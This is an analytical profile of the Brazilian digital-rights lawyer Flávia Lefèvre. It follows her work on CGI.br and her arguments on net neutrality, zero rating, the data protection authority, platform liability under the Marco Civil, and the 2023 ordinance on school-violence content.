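# Flávia Lefèvre on AI and platform regulation in Brazil

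## Her career and the Brazilian internet rules she works with

Flávia Lefèvre Guimarães is a Brazilian lawyer who specialises in consumer law and digital rights. From 2014 to 2020 she held one of the four civil-society seats on the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which also includes members from government, business and academia. Much of her early work concerned public services such as telecommunications and energy. In her later work on social media and artificial intelligence, she applies the consumer-law principle that a company supplying a service owes its users safety, whatever technology it uses. Brazil's Congress passed a general internet law in 2014, and lawmakers, judges and campaigners have disputed ever since how far companies should be responsible for what users post and for what algorithms do with it.

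### From consumer law to the internet

CGI.br's website has a curriculum vitae that Lefèvre dated 14 January 2011, three years before she joined the committee. She earned her bachelor's and master's degrees at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP). Her dissertation, defended in November 1997, was on the procedure courts use to disregard a company's separate legal personality and hold the people behind it liable. In 1998 she published a book on the same subject under the Consumer Code, Brazil's 1990 consumer protection law.

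Alongside private practice, Lefèvre worked for two consumer organisations. At Idec, she coordinated a project on consumers and public services from 1998 to 2001 and led the legal department in 1999 and 2000. In 2001 she became legal consultant to Proteste and joined its board, serving until July 2005. She represented consumer organisations on the advisory council of Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, from February 2006 to February 2009.

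Lefèvre joined CGI.br by election. Non-profit organisations, known in Brazil as the "third sector", elect four of its members, whom ministers then formally appoint. Under the rules that the science and communications ministry, MCTIC (2016), issued for the 2017 contest, each accredited organisation voted for a single candidate. In 2014 the third-sector result became final after nobody appealed by the 3 April deadline, according to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 04 de Abril 2014* (2014), the minutes of its 4 April meeting. Three ministers then named Lefèvre a full member for three years from 31 May 2014, in Casa Civil da Presidência da República's *Portaria Interministerial Nº 784, de 31 de Julho de 2014* (2014). That August, CGI.br (2014) made her joint coordinator, with a business representative, of its advisory chamber on universal access and digital inclusion.

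She won a second three-year term, starting on 1 June 2017, and ministers confirmed it in Casa Civil da Presidência da República's *Portaria Interministerial Nº 3.803 de 7 de julho de 2017* (2017). Her last meeting was on 29 May 2020, two days before the term ended.

Her ties to campaigning groups are harder to date. The news outlet Brasil de Fato introduced her as part of both Proteste and the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (the Coalition) when she spoke at a national meeting on the right to communication, apparently in May 2017. A short undated biography, Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Flávia Lefèvre*, lists her as a CGI.br representative and a member of the council of Intervozes. Brasil de Fato still described her as a member of Intervozes and the Coalition in an interview soon after Brazil's 5G frequency auction, which suggests late 2021. Her current work is less clear. An interview on Itabira Online,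 whose contents place it in April 2023, presents her only as a lawyer in consumer law and digital rights, with no affiliation.

Intervozes is a collective that has campaigned for the right to communication since 2003, according to APC's *Iara Moura*, a profile of the collective's executive coordinator. The Coalition is a wider network of civil-society and academic organisations that includes Intervozes. It grew out of "Marco Civil Já!", a movement to pass the 2014 internet law. It had 56 member organisations in 2023, according to its election guide (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2023). The guide's July 2026 edition lists 43 (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2026).

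Coalizão Direitos na Rede also backs candidates for CGI.br. In its *Plataforma em defesa dos direitos digitais* (2023), three candidates committed to a programme that included universal internet access, stronger data protection, public regulation of platforms and AI rules based on human rights. Lefèvre was not one of the candidates, and the signatories were all organisations, including Intervozes. The programme is therefore evidence of what her allies wanted, but only indirect evidence of what she did.

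### What CGI.br can and cannot decide

The federal government set up the committee in May 1995 and gave it its present legal basis in the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 4.829, de 3 de setembro de 2003* (2003). Fanfa and Albuquerque count 21 members in *Sociologia política e governança digital* (2023), eight of whom the government names. The ministerial orders that appointed Lefèvre list twelve more: four from business, four from the third sector, three from the scientific community and one recognised expert on the internet. The last seat belongs to the national council of state secretaries for science and technology. The third sector is therefore a small minority, and a third-sector councillor who wants the committee to adopt a position has to win over telecoms companies and ministries.

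CGI.br's firmest powers are over the internet's technical infrastructure. *CGI.br e a governança da Internet no Brasil* (Santos, 2019), a presentation by a member of the committee's staff, lists among its tasks registering domain names, allocating internet addresses and administering the .br domain. A non-profit company, NIC.br, does the daily work. On wider policy, the committee sets "strategic guidelines", proposes research programmes and gives advice.

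The April 2014 meeting showed how little force a guideline carries. The committee wanted Brazilian networks to adopt IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, and considered a resolution that "recommended" the change. Renato Martini, who represented the president's office, disliked the word because it made an urgent matter sound optional, but he conceded that there was no other way, since CGI.br has no mandate to order anything. After a long discussion, the members approved the recommendation with small changes.

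The 2014 internet law gave the committee slightly more influence. A speaker at a hearing held by CGI.br (2017) cited two provisions: the government must hear the committee before it regulates exceptions to equal treatment of internet traffic, and public authorities must involve it in developing the network. The requirement to hear the committee does not give it a vote.

Lefèvre's final meeting illustrates how the committee uses its influence. According to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 29 de Maio de 2020* (2020), members learned that the Senate might vote within days on a bill against disinformation. With no stronger means available, they agreed to send legislators a letter asking for wider debate, publish a note that Lefèvre would help prepare, and have the coordinator telephone the presidents of the two houses.

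CGI.br councillors speak for the sector that chose them. According to the minutes of the December 2017 meeting (CGI.br, 2017), one participant complained that some members had gone to outside events in CGI.br's name and voiced only their own sector's opinion. Lefèvre's remarks in meetings are therefore her own, and they become the committee's position only if the committee adopts them.

### The Marco Civil

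Law 12.965 of 2014, the Marco Civil, sets out the rights and duties of internet users, providers and the state. It began partly as a response to a computer crime bill that Congress was discussing around 2007. The bill's opponents argued that Brazil should define civil rights online before it defined offences. An online consultation in 2009 drew more than 800 contributions, a second in 2010 drew over 2,000, and Brazil held ten public hearings between 2012 and 2014, according to *Marco Civil da Internet*, a review of the law's first six months by Marques, Tresca and colleagues for the free-expression organisation ARTIGO 19. The law took effect on 23 June 2014. Three parts of it matter for Lefèvre's work.

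The Marco Civil describes internet access as essential to the exercise of citizenship, which gives lawyers a ground for treating a connection more like water or electricity than an ordinary purchase. In the 5G interview with Brasil de Fato, Lefèvre said that Anatel should have designed the auction around universal access, which she considers a right under both the constitution and the Marco Civil. However, the inference from "essential" to a specific obligation on the winning companies is her own, and the regulator evidently did not share it.

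The law also requires net neutrality, which means network operators must treat all data alike, whatever its content, source or application. An operator that also sells films may not slow down a rival's video service to make its own look better. A guide by Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2016) explains that your internet provider cannot discriminate against your packets of data, so you are free to watch Netflix or search Wikipedia. The law allows technical exceptions and left their details to later regulation. Lefèvre later used the rule against mobile plans that exempt chosen applications from the data allowance.

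The third part is liability. Article 19 (the organisation ARTIGO 19 is not named after it) covers damage from content posted by third parties. A platform can owe compensation for such damage only if it receives a specific court order and fails to make the content unavailable within the deadline and the technical limits of its service. The order is void unless it identifies the material clearly enough to locate it beyond doubt.

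Suppose that Ana runs a bakery and a neighbour posts on a social network that she knowingly sells spoiled food, which is false.

On Monday Ana asks the platform to remove the post. The platform can refuse, and if it does, it owes her nothing under Article 19 for the harm the post continues to cause, even if her complaint is right. Article 19 doesn't protect the neighbour, who can owe her damages from the start.

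On Wednesday she goes to a small-claims court, which Article 19 allows for disputes over honour and reputation. The judge can order removal without waiting for the final ruling if there is unequivocal proof of the facts, a plausible claim and a well-founded fear of damage that would be hard to repair, but must also consider the public's interest in keeping the content available. If the order reaches the platform at noon on Thursday, gives the address of the post and allows 48 hours, the platform has until noon on Saturday to remove it. If the post is still up after that, and the platform could have removed it, the platform becomes liable.

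Under Article 21, liability can begin earlier for one kind of content. If the neighbour had posted a private video of Ana naked or having sex, her own notice on Monday would have been enough, provided that it identified the material. A platform that then failed to act diligently would be secondarily liable, after the person who posted the video. Only the victim or a legal representative can send such a notice. Article 19 leaves copyright to separate legislation.

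Marques and colleagues defend the court-order rule, arguing that a company facing lawsuits over its users' posts will delete too much, and that companies lack the training to judge what is lawful. They would have preferred a rule with no exceptions. They also found that small-claims cases, though quick, often end in settlements that take down legitimate posts or forbid a person to post again, and that the law on those courts provides no appeal against interim orders. The notice rule also failed in the case of a young woman known as Fran, whose intimate video spread so widely that nobody could identify every copy.

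In the bakery example, however, Ana bears the delay and the work of going to court, while the platform can wait and may be earning money from the attention. Critics have made this complaint about Article 19 ever since, and the Supreme Federal Court (STF), Brazil's constitutional court, has now changed the rule.

### The duty to supply a safe service

The Consumer Code governs relations between suppliers and their customers, and liability under it does not require a court order first. Under Article 14, a supplier must compensate consumers for damage from a defective service even if nobody proves that the supplier was careless. A service is defective when it lacks the safety that a consumer can reasonably expect, given how the supplier provides it and the risks it normally carries. The supplier is not liable if it proves that there was no defect, or that the consumer or a third party was solely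 to blame.

This last defence is an obvious one for a platform. In Ana's case, the platform would argue that the neighbour alone wrote the lie, and that the Marco Civil, as the newer and more specific law, determines when a platform must pay for a user's lie. That argument seems strong to me for a post the platform only hosted.

The answer is weaker once the platform has itself acted, such as by selling an advertisement or pushing the post to thousands of people who never looked for it. At her last CGI.br meeting, Lefèvre defended the principle that platforms should not be held responsible for third parties' content, and asked the committee to add that they remain responsible for their own acts when those acts break other laws. According to CGI.br's record, she described the two as very distinct things that the debate had failed to separate.

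By April 2023 she was describing the duty in the Consumer Code's terms. She told an interviewer, in a piece on Itabira Online, that platforms must provide an environment that does not endanger people's health, life or dignity, and that their practices were breaching this duty. She linked the breach to how the companies earn money, saying that violent and hateful content draws more engagement, which brings in more revenue. If she is right, the service itself creates part of the danger, and it becomes much harder for a platform to defend itself by blaming a third party. A claimant would still have to show that the platform's choices, and not the post alone, caused the damage, and outsiders can rarely see how a ranking system selects posts.

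## Net neutrality, the 2018 election and personal data, 2015 to 2021

### Facebook's Internet.org

In April 2015 Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and President Dilma Rousseff announced a partnership to give poor Brazilians free internet connections through Internet.org, a Facebook project already running in parts of Latin America, Africa and Asia. Proteste, which Lefèvre was then advising, and 33 other organisations wrote to Rousseff to condemn the deal, as Borges (2015) reported in El País. Lefèvre told the newspaper that the president was being erratic, because Rousseff had said in a video that the agreement would be closed in June, but the presidential palace then replied to the letter that there was no launch date. "The first problem is lack of transparency," Lefèvre said.

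At a Chamber of Deputies committee hearing on the project on 30 June, Ministério das Comunicações (2015) told deputies that no formal agreement existed and that three ministries were checking whether the project complied with Brazilian law. Facebook had told officials that it planned drones to carry a signal to remote areas, pilot schemes to lower the cost of access, such as one in Heliópolis in São Paulo, and a free package of basic services offered through local mobile operators. The dispute was mostly over the free package, which would give access to only some services, not the whole internet.

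In *O Marco Civil da Internet*, her slides for the hearing, Lefèvre Guimarães (2015) first argued that the Marco Civil had made internet access an essential service of public interest, because it gives public authorities powers and duties to guarantee that access. This is a reason for governments to build networks and lower prices. It does not by itself forbid a company from offering more limited access for free, so she needed other arguments against Facebook.

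Article 9 of the Marco Civil, the net neutrality rule, also requires operators to offer their services on non-discriminatory commercial terms. Its ban on blocking and filtering content covers both free and paid connections, so Facebook could not avoid the rule by offering free access. The Marco Civil protects companies' freedom to choose a business model only if the model does not conflict with the law's other principles.

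Lefèvre also argued from consumer law that the name "Internet.org" was misleading advertising, because the service was not internet access by international standards and "org" suggests an organisation with no commercial aims. She also saw a tied sale, which Brazilian consumer law prohibits, and noted that Facebook had not told CGI.br how long the free access would last or how it would choose the areas to serve. Her point about the name holds even for someone who rejects her reading of Article 9, since a customer who believes that a handful of applications is the internet has been misinformed. In her closing slides, she described the project as a modern form of colonialism and borrowed from Marx to explain it.

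The Communications Ministry's figures complicated both sides' claims. All nine countries it compared protected net neutrality in law, but only four banned zero rating, one of them with a qualification. A neutrality law therefore doesn't settle whether zero rating is allowed. The ministry also cited a survey on why Brazilians stayed offline, in which 70% gave lack of need or interest as a reason and only 26% said they could not afford access, the barrier that free applications would have removed.

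### The case against zero rating

Internet.org was a form of zero rating, in which using chosen applications doesn't count against a mobile plan's data allowance. According to the ministry's slides, 45% of mobile operators worldwide zero-rated at least one application, and 65% of those included Facebook. Brazilian operators sold such plans with or without Internet.org, and Lefèvre continued to argue against them for years.

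Lefèvre started from how Brazilians connect to the internet. In her speech at the 2018 Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy, she said Brazil had 220 million connections, 190 million of them on mobile phones. That July, at the forum's Latin American and Caribbean counterpart in Buenos Aires, she said most users had monthly plans capped at between 200 megabytes and 1 gigabyte, according to LACIGF's *Concerns Regarding Net Neutrality and the Future of the Internet* (2018). That is about 7 to 33 megabytes a day. After the allowance runs out, only Facebook and WhatsApp still work.

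Lefèvre saw several harms in these plans. Once their data allowance runs out, users see only what the platform's owner and its algorithms select for the rest of the month. Companies still collect their personal data, which she described as a way to make money from the lack of infrastructure. The plans also hurt competition, because a new messaging service can hardly win customers from one that works after the allowance is used up. The contracts behind the offers are opaque, and three operators held about 80% of the market. In her IGF speech, she added that free applications excuse governments from building networks.

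Suppose João's mobile data allowance runs out on the 20th of the month, and the next day a friend sends him a WhatsApp link to a shocking story about a candidate. He can read the headline in the message because WhatsApp is free on his plan. He can't open the story or search for other reports, because data for other sites isn't free. He can still forward the headline to his family at no charge.

Data-Pop Alliance's *The High Cost of "Free" Data* describes a case like João's as one way disinformation spreads in Brazil. This is plausible, but the essay does not measure how often it happens, and people with plenty of mobile data also share stories they have not opened.

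João's situation also supports the operators' case, because if the law banned zero rating and nothing else changed, he would lose WhatsApp on the 20th as well. Fernando Latterza of Telefónica, who spoke alongside Lefèvre in Buenos Aires, defended the plans as an innovation that gives users their favourite applications and saves them data. Telefónica understood neutrality as a duty not to block content or discriminate between kinds of traffic. Latterza thought competition and clear information protected customers better than specific rules.

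Officials from the Chilean and Colombian regulators said that they judged zero rating case by case, although the Colombian thought the approach would need review. Lefèvre wanted rules set in advance. Under case-by-case control, a plan stays on sale until somebody shows that it does harm, and meanwhile users get used to the free applications. A rule set in advance avoids that delay but may also ban a harmless offer. European practice lay somewhere in between. In her report on the previous year's forum, *12º IGF 2017*, Lefèvre Guimarães (2018) noted that a European speaker described a preference for light regulation after the fact, but said that only four of 28 national regulators had found zero rating free of competition or neutrality problems.

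Brazil's competition authority, CADE, dismissed an inquiry into public prosecutors' complaint that Claro, TIM, Oi and Vivo offered zero-rated applications while blocking or slowing others, according to the law firm Azevedo Sette. CADE was applying competition law, and a practice can comply with that law but still breach the Marco Civil. In *A aplicação do modelo de exceção a práticas discriminatórias de tráfego*, Diógenes and Costa (2023) argue that CADE discarded net neutrality in favour of "network diversity", an idea associated with the American scholar Christopher Yoo. They say this contradicted the Marco Civil, which prohibits discrimination in advance and then lists the exceptions. Their objection fits the structure of Article 9, but the article's wording leaves room for dispute over whether charging different prices for data counts as treating it differently.

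### Five years of neutrality rules

A presidential decree of May 2016 specified the exceptions to Article 9 and prohibited operators from giving some packets priority because of a commercial contract. Five years later CGI.br's internet forum debated the results, and Azevedo summarised the debate in *Retrospectiva de 5 anos de regulamentação da neutralidade de rede no Brasil*. Lefèvre credited Article 9 with keeping Brazil's internet from becoming like cable television, where customers buy bundles of channels. She complained that Anatel, CADE and the national consumer secretariat, which shared responsibility for enforcement and were supposed to follow CGI.br's guidelines, had not coordinated.

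She also said that the debate should focus more on access and less on zero rating, which is perhaps her best answer to João's loss of WhatsApp. She said that at least 80 million Brazilians went online by smartphone with data allowances of up to 1 gigabyte. Citing the industry association Abrintel, she said that each mobile antenna should serve 1,500 users, but that the average was 3,500 in São Paulo, one of Brazil's best-equipped cities, and as high as 18,000 on its outskirts. Brazil, she said, had spent less than 5% of its telecommunications universal service fund on expanding access.

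The other panellists accepted some of this. Tais Niffinegger of Anatel agreed that infrastructure was a bottleneck and that the agencies needed to coordinate better, but said the communications ministry was responsible for policy on extending access. Rosauro Baretta, a business representative on CGI.br, said competition was healthy in fixed broadband, which had more than 20,000 companies, but much weaker in mobile service, which had four and might soon have three. One argument in the debate was that zero rating eased the effects of poor connectivity without fixing it, and the panellists agreed that Brazil should discuss ways to improve its connections.

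Lefèvre and Marcos Urupá, a researcher at the University of Brasília, differed over what customers can find out. Urupá said that users cannot tell whether an operator is slowing an application for technical or commercial reasons. In response to his freedom-of-information request, Anatel had said that no rule obliges operators to provide a tool for checking. Lefèvre objected that the 2016 decree expressly requires operators to inform consumers about how they manage traffic. Both statements can be true, because an operator can publish a description of its traffic management without giving customers a way to test it. This is a gap in a system that relies partly on complaints.

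### WhatsApp and the 2018 election

Speaking for the Coalition at the IGF in Geneva in December 2017, Lefèvre warned of the abuse of personal data and the spread of false information during the 2018 presidential campaign.

At the CGI.br debate, an audience member asked how zero rating was connected to fake news, and Lefèvre answered by describing the 2018 election. She said the people behind the disinformation campaign had combined data from Facebook and WhatsApp to direct messages to particular voters, and that public debate about the election had been concentrated on those two platforms and YouTube. She saw the same pattern in disinformation about COVID-19. She said the poorest users were the most exposed, with dependence on capped plans ranging from over 60% of users in class C to almost 90% in class E. Brazilian surveys sort households into classes from A, the richest, to E, the poorest.

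These figures support her claim about exposure. They do not show that users with data caps believed or forwarded more falsehoods than others, or that the messages changed votes. Her separate claim about targeting would need evidence of who obtained which data and how.

Demi Getschko, the head of NIC.br, gave a simpler explanation in NIC.br's *Why WhatsApp is Brazil's go-to political weapon*, saying that a network spreads false news in proportion to its size. WhatsApp had about 120 million users in Brazil. According to the same article, deals with phone companies had made it more accessible, so zero rating may have mattered more by helping to put so many people on one application than by leaving links unopened.

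WhatsApp chose remedies that did not change those deals. Facebook's *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* lists limits on forwarding, labels on forwarded messages, more control for group administrators and work with Comprova, a fact-checking project of 24 media organisations. João could see from a label that his friend had not written the message, but he still could not open the article.

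### Why she wanted every sector in the room

Lefèvre preferred internet rules to be made by bodies that include government, companies, researchers and civil society. In Buenos Aires she was concerned that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency in which governments make the decisions, had been taking up internet questions and might extend its role at a conference later that year. In her slides for the 2015 hearing, she had said that neutrality goes beyond technical matters and involves human rights and constitutional guarantees such as equality, privacy and freedom of expression. This reasoning applies equally to a national telecoms regulator, whose expertise in networks and licences does not obviously qualify it to judge such matters.

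The Marco Civil only partly follows this idea, since the president regulates the exceptions to neutrality after consulting both CGI.br and Anatel. In July 2015, before that regulation was issued, Lefèvre coordinated a public panel on the subject (CGI.br, 2015).

Including every sector has drawbacks. The operators who profit from zero rating are represented too, and a body that relies on agreement may produce guidelines that nobody enforces. Lefèvre's approach seems to work better for writing rules than for applying them, since she herself complained in 2021 that the agencies had failed to act together on CGI.br's guidelines.

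### The data protection law

In her Geneva speech, Lefèvre asked other countries to support a Brazilian data protection law. She said the Marco Civil contained principles on personal data but not enough detail to govern how companies and governments collect and use it. Such rules had existed in Europe for more than 20 years, and eight Latin American countries had passed their own. She blamed the delay on corporate lobbying and a widespread belief that privacy was already lost and that applications were free. That October, the Coalition had launched a campaign called "You Are Your Data".

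Congress passed the law, known as the LGPD, in July 2018, and President Michel Temer signed it in August. He vetoed the chapter creating the ANPD, the authority that would enforce it, which left the law without an enforcer. In a document published by Achados e Pedidos, the government attributed the veto to a "defect of initiative", meaning that the authority had entered the bill by an irregular route. The objection therefore concerned who may propose a public body, not whether Brazil needed one.

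Temer created the ANPD four months later, just before leaving office, through *Medida Provisória nº 869, de 27 de dezembro de 2018*. A provisional measure has the force of law immediately but lapses unless Congress approves it. Congress had designed the ANPD as a separate public body with administrative independence and its own finances, but Temer put it inside the presidency.

Lefèvre has made no known public statement on how the ANPD should be organised. The closest she came was in her May 2018 report on the 2017 forum, where she recorded speakers from Argentina, Colombia and Chile saying that the lack of a guarantor authority had weakened their data protection laws. But the Coalition took a clear position, which the journalist Bia Barbosa presented in the Senate. In *Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, Barbosa explained that the ANPD has to supervise the state as well as companies,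 and that a body under the president's chief of staff would be investigating its own superiors. The president would appoint all five directors without a Senate hearing, and the chief of staff could open proceedings that led to their removal. A promise of no extra spending would make it hard to hire specialists.

Barbosa also objected to the ANPD's loss of powers. The measure had weakened its ability to demand information from public bodies about their use of data and removed its power to make rules on impact reports, which describe the risks of a use of data and the steps taken to reduce them. Barbosa cited research showing that, of more than 120 data protection laws worldwide, only about 20% did not create an independent authority.

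In May 2019 Congress repaired some of this. Congresso em Foco reported that the new text guaranteed the ANPD technical and decision-making autonomy, required Senate hearings for directors, and restored its powers over audits and impact reports. It also created a 23-member advisory council with a place for CGI.br. The ANPD stayed inside the presidency, but this status was transitional, and the government could turn it into a separate body within two years. Other losses remained, including the right under the 2018 law to have a human review a decision made entirely by machine. Congress left human review to depend on later ANPD rules.

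President Jair Bolsonaro signed the result as Law 13.853 in July 2019, with further vetoes. One veto stopped the ANPD from charging fees for its services, on the ground that its place in the direct administration was only transitional (Presidência da República, 2019). Bruna Santos of the digital-rights group Coding Rights welcomed the new authority but told Brasil de Fato that it had autonomy only over its decisions, not over its money or organisation. Moving the authority out of the direct administration also depended on the executive, which had to agree to give up control.

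The government approved the structure of the data protection authority (ANPD) in August 2020 and appointed its first directors that November, more than two years after the LGPD became law, according to the timeline in Ortunho Junior's *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (2025). In June 2022 the ANPD became a "special autarchy", a public body with its own legal personality that is not subordinate to any ministry. Law 14.460 confirmed the change that October.

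This was close to what Congress had written in 2018 and what the Coalition had asked for. Araújo, in *Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados como Autarquia Especial*, argues that the new status consolidated the ANPD's independence. The Blavatnik School of Government is more cautious in *The Path Forward for the Brazilian National Data Protection Authority (ANPD)* (2023), which examines the gaps in autonomy and capacity that remained. The second view addresses more of Barbosa's warnings, since a change of legal form does not provide staff or money.

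The ANPD's duties have since grown beyond the LGPD. In September 2025 Brazil passed a law to protect children online, the ECA Digital, and a decree made the ANPD the autonomous authority responsible for it. By December its president, Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Junior, was presenting it as an "agency" rather than an "authority", as in its original name. Provisional Measure 1.317 of 2025 also dealt with its posts and budget. In its summary, the Senado Federal put the expected budget impact at R$2.13 million from August 2025 and R$5.11 million in each of the next two years. The sitting directors were to serve out their original terms.

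## What platforms should answer for, 2018 to 2026

### The court-order rule

At the 2018 Internet Governance Forum in Paris, French President Emmanuel Macron proposed that platforms remove content without a court order. Lefèvre objected in her report on the forum and defended the Marco Civil's court-order rule, Article 19, but she held platforms responsible for their own handling of personal data and the flow of information.

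A year later she defended the rule inside CGI.br. On 22 November 2019 the councillors learned that the STF had scheduled two appeals on the constitutionality of Article 19 for 4 December. The coordinator, Maximiliano Martinhão, thought it almost impossible to do anything in time, according to the minutes, CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 22 de Novembro de 2019* (2019). Lefèvre argued that the committee should at least publish a note, because Article 19 was directly related to one of the ten internet principles it had adopted in 2009. Martinhão assigned the draft to her and Alexander Castro, who represented the telecoms infrastructure companies.

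Lefèvre had spent years fighting telecoms companies over zero rating, but on this issue they had reasons to agree with her. Castro told the same meeting that authorities were increasingly asking network operators to block illegal content, 85% of which was outside Brazil. He warned that companies could become private censors.

The committee defended the existing wording of Article 19 in CGI.br's *Nota pública reconhecendo a importância do disposto no art. 19*, apparently the note that Lefèvre and Castro drafted. It relied on the 2009 principle that action against illegal acts online should reach those ultimately responsible and not "the means of access and transport". That phrase describes a telecoms operator better than a social network, which also chooses who sees the posts it carries. The note does not mention platforms' responsibility for their own acts, the point Lefèvre had made after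 Paris and would ask the committee to add to another text in May 2020. Since the other councillors had to approve the wording, the omission is weak evidence of her own view.

The court did not rule that December. It took another five and a half years, and in the meantime Congress tried to write new rules itself.

### The "fake news bill"

Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced PL 2630 in 2020. On 29 May, the day of Lefèvre's last CGI.br meeting, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, which then had 38 member organisations, published a technical note on the bill, *Combater desinformação assegurando liberdade de expressão e privacidade* (2020). The Coalition wanted a longer debate, but it also proposed changes because the Senate seemed about to vote.

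The fiercest dispute was over identifying users. The Senate's rapporteur, Angelo Coronel, kept a requirement in his version that people link new social media accounts to identity documents and telephone numbers. Coalition members told Brasil de Fato that this violated privacy and would keep some people off social networks. In a letter on the website of APC, an international network of digital-rights groups, organisations welcomed the idea of rules on transparency and fair moderation but asked legislators to reject the text and postpone the vote. The Senate passed the bill on 30 June.

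By September the Coalition was trying to improve the bill in the Chamber of Deputies. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2020) proposed amendments to extend the transparency duties to search engines, which also earn money from advertising, can spread disinformation and are just as opaque.

Orlando Silva, the Chamber's rapporteur, then rewrote the bill. In April 2023 Coutinho and Kira (2023), in *PL das Fake News na regulação da internet*, pointed out that its nickname had become misleading, because it went well beyond punishing people who promote or finance disinformation. Platforms would have to tell users when they moderated their content and give them a way to appeal. Silva's draft also changed the rules on liability:

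- Under Article 6, a social network or search engine would share liability for a user's content if it had taken money to extend its reach.
- Articles 11 and 12 dealt with content that amounts to certain crimes. If platforms had not acted diligently to contain it, a "security protocol" could temporarily weaken their protection from liability.

Suppose a man posts a video selling a fake cure, and a viewer believes it and falls ill. Under Article 19 of the Marco Civil, the platform owes the viewer nothing unless it has disobeyed a court order to remove the video. Under Silva's Article 6, the platform could be liable without such an order if the seller had paid it to promote the video. Otherwise, Article 19 would still apply unless a security protocol was in force.

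In a public note on the draft, CGI.br supported both changes. It still considered Article 19 constitutional and wanted to keep it as the general rule. But it argued that social networks and search engines were no longer neutral intermediaries, because they direct content through algorithms and paid promotion. The law therefore had to go further than the Marco Civil, in its view, with safeguards to keep platforms from indiscriminately deleting legitimate posts. This position is much closer to Lefèvre's distinction than the 2019 note was, but she had left the committee before Silva wrote his draft, so the note is not her work.

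The Coalition now campaigned for regulation. On 28 April 2023 it called democratic public regulation of platforms essential, and on 1 May it published ten questions and answers about the bill. That July, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Contribuições para a Consulta do CGI.br sobre Regulação de Plataformas Digitais* (2023) cited both texts and argued that legal rules should limit platforms' power and that users should be able to appeal against moderation. The bill had changed more than the Coalition's position since 2020, when the Coalition mainly objected to a burden on users and was already asking for more transparency from companies.

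Congresso em Foco's *Oposição usa fake news contra PL 2630 e leva vantagem* reported that the Chamber had agreed on 25 April to treat the bill as urgent and had set the vote for 2 May. It also found the bill's opponents ahead on social media. Researchers at NetLab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, reported that Google, Meta, Spotify and the media company Brasil Paralelo had spread advertisements against the bill without telling users they were advertisements. The justice minister, Flávio Dino, cited this research when the national consumer secretariat, Senacon, took action against Google, according to Cleber Toledo's *Secretaria Nacional do Consumidor exige que Google também divulgue argumentos a favor*.

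Senacon also required Google to publicise arguments for the bill, which the government supported. This is much harder to defend than making a company label its advertisements, which is ordinary consumer protection. The requirement must have helped opponents who said the bill would lead to state control of speech.

On 2 May Silva asked for more time, and the Chamber did not vote. By December the bill was dormant, the Coalition activist Paulo Rená told a seminar covered by Itabira Online. He expected it to return before the 2024 municipal elections but doubted that the proposals would be effective. Instead, in April 2024 the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, announced a working group to prepare a new text. Two years later Congress had still not passed a platform regulation bill, as CGI.br noted in its *Nota pública sobre os Decretos nos. 12.975/2026 e 12.976/2026* (2026).

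Lefèvre made no known public statement on Silva's draft, and the Coalition's campaign does not establish her own opinion of it. Her main statement on platforms from those weeks was about a government order.

### Ordinance 351

In early 2023 Brazil suffered a series of attacks on schools, and threats of further attacks spread online across the country. On 12 April Dino signed the Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública's *Portaria MJSP nº 351, de 12 de abril de 2023* (2023), an order that took effect without a vote in Congress.

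The ordinance required platforms to immediately remove content promoting violence against schools when the competent authorities asked. They also had to moderate content actively, keep assessing the risk of new threats, and tell Senacon how their recommendation algorithms worked, according to Congresso em Foco. Senacon sent its first notices to companies the next day.

Itabira Online published Lefèvre's interview a few days later, with an account of the ordinance's other powers. Platforms had to give the police data that could identify a user or the device behind a post. The national public security secretariat, Senasp, could tell them to block new profiles from an internet address already linked to illegal activity. Senasp would also build a database of illegal links, images and videos so that platforms' automated systems could find and delete copies. The ordinance set no deadline for removals,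 but Dino said the normal limit would be two hours. Companies that disobeyed risked fines of up to R$12 million and, in the worst cases, suspension of their services in Brazil.

Lefèvre said she supported the ordinance and began with the duty of safety in consumer law. She called content that glorifies violence "unequivocally illegal" and said a company with that duty could not stay passive while it circulated. She said platforms had taken an active part in spreading hatred and illegal speech since 2017, citing the pandemic and the elections of 2018 and 2022 as examples of the damage. The ordinance was based on a similar view. In it, the ministry described platforms as mediators rather than neutral agents, because they decide what each user sees and how far a post travels.

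Her other argument was based on proportionality, the principle for resolving a conflict between two rights. She weighed freedom of expression against the safety of children, teenagers and their parents, whom she described as the targets of a terrorist campaign, and thought the measure proportionate given what was at risk. Her only criticism was that the ministry had called the measures exceptional and emergency ones without saying when they would end.

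Experts and civil-society groups worried about the ordinance's effect on free speech and objected that an administrative act let the government have posts removed and even suspend a whole network. Senator Eduardo Girão's *Projeto de Decreto Legislativo n° 132, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023) proposed that Congress suspend the ordinance, but by March 2025 the proposal was still waiting for a new rapporteur. Google told the reporters that it was working with the authorities and already answered thousands of official requests for data, and it did not attack the ordinance.

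Lefèvre's proportionality argument is incomplete. Brazilian courts usually ask whether a milder measure would work as well before they weigh one right against the other, and a milder measure was available. Dino took the two-hour limit from the electoral courts, where judges issued the orders during the 2022 election, but the ministry applied it without a judge. Lefèvre did not explain in the interview why a judge on emergency duty could not have issued such orders for threats against schools. Her complaint about the missing end date partly raises this objection, because a measure is no longer necessary once the emergency has ended.

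The ordinance also covered more than the content she defended removing. Its official summary covers material that is "flagrantly" illegal, prejudicial or harmful. Removing an announcement of an attack is easy to justify, but a distressed teenager's post about an earlier attack, or a news photograph of it, could harm some readers and still be lawful. The rule on internet addresses had another weakness, because mobile operators often put many customers behind one address, so a block aimed at one customer can affect the others.

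### Did she change her mind?

Lefèvre opposed content removal without a court order in 2018 but supported it in 2023. Her distinction between users' speech and a platform's own conduct partly reconciles these positions. When a company assesses risks, explains its recommendation system or stops promoting violent videos, it is changing its own service. Lefèvre could demand all of that in both years without giving up any part of Article 19.

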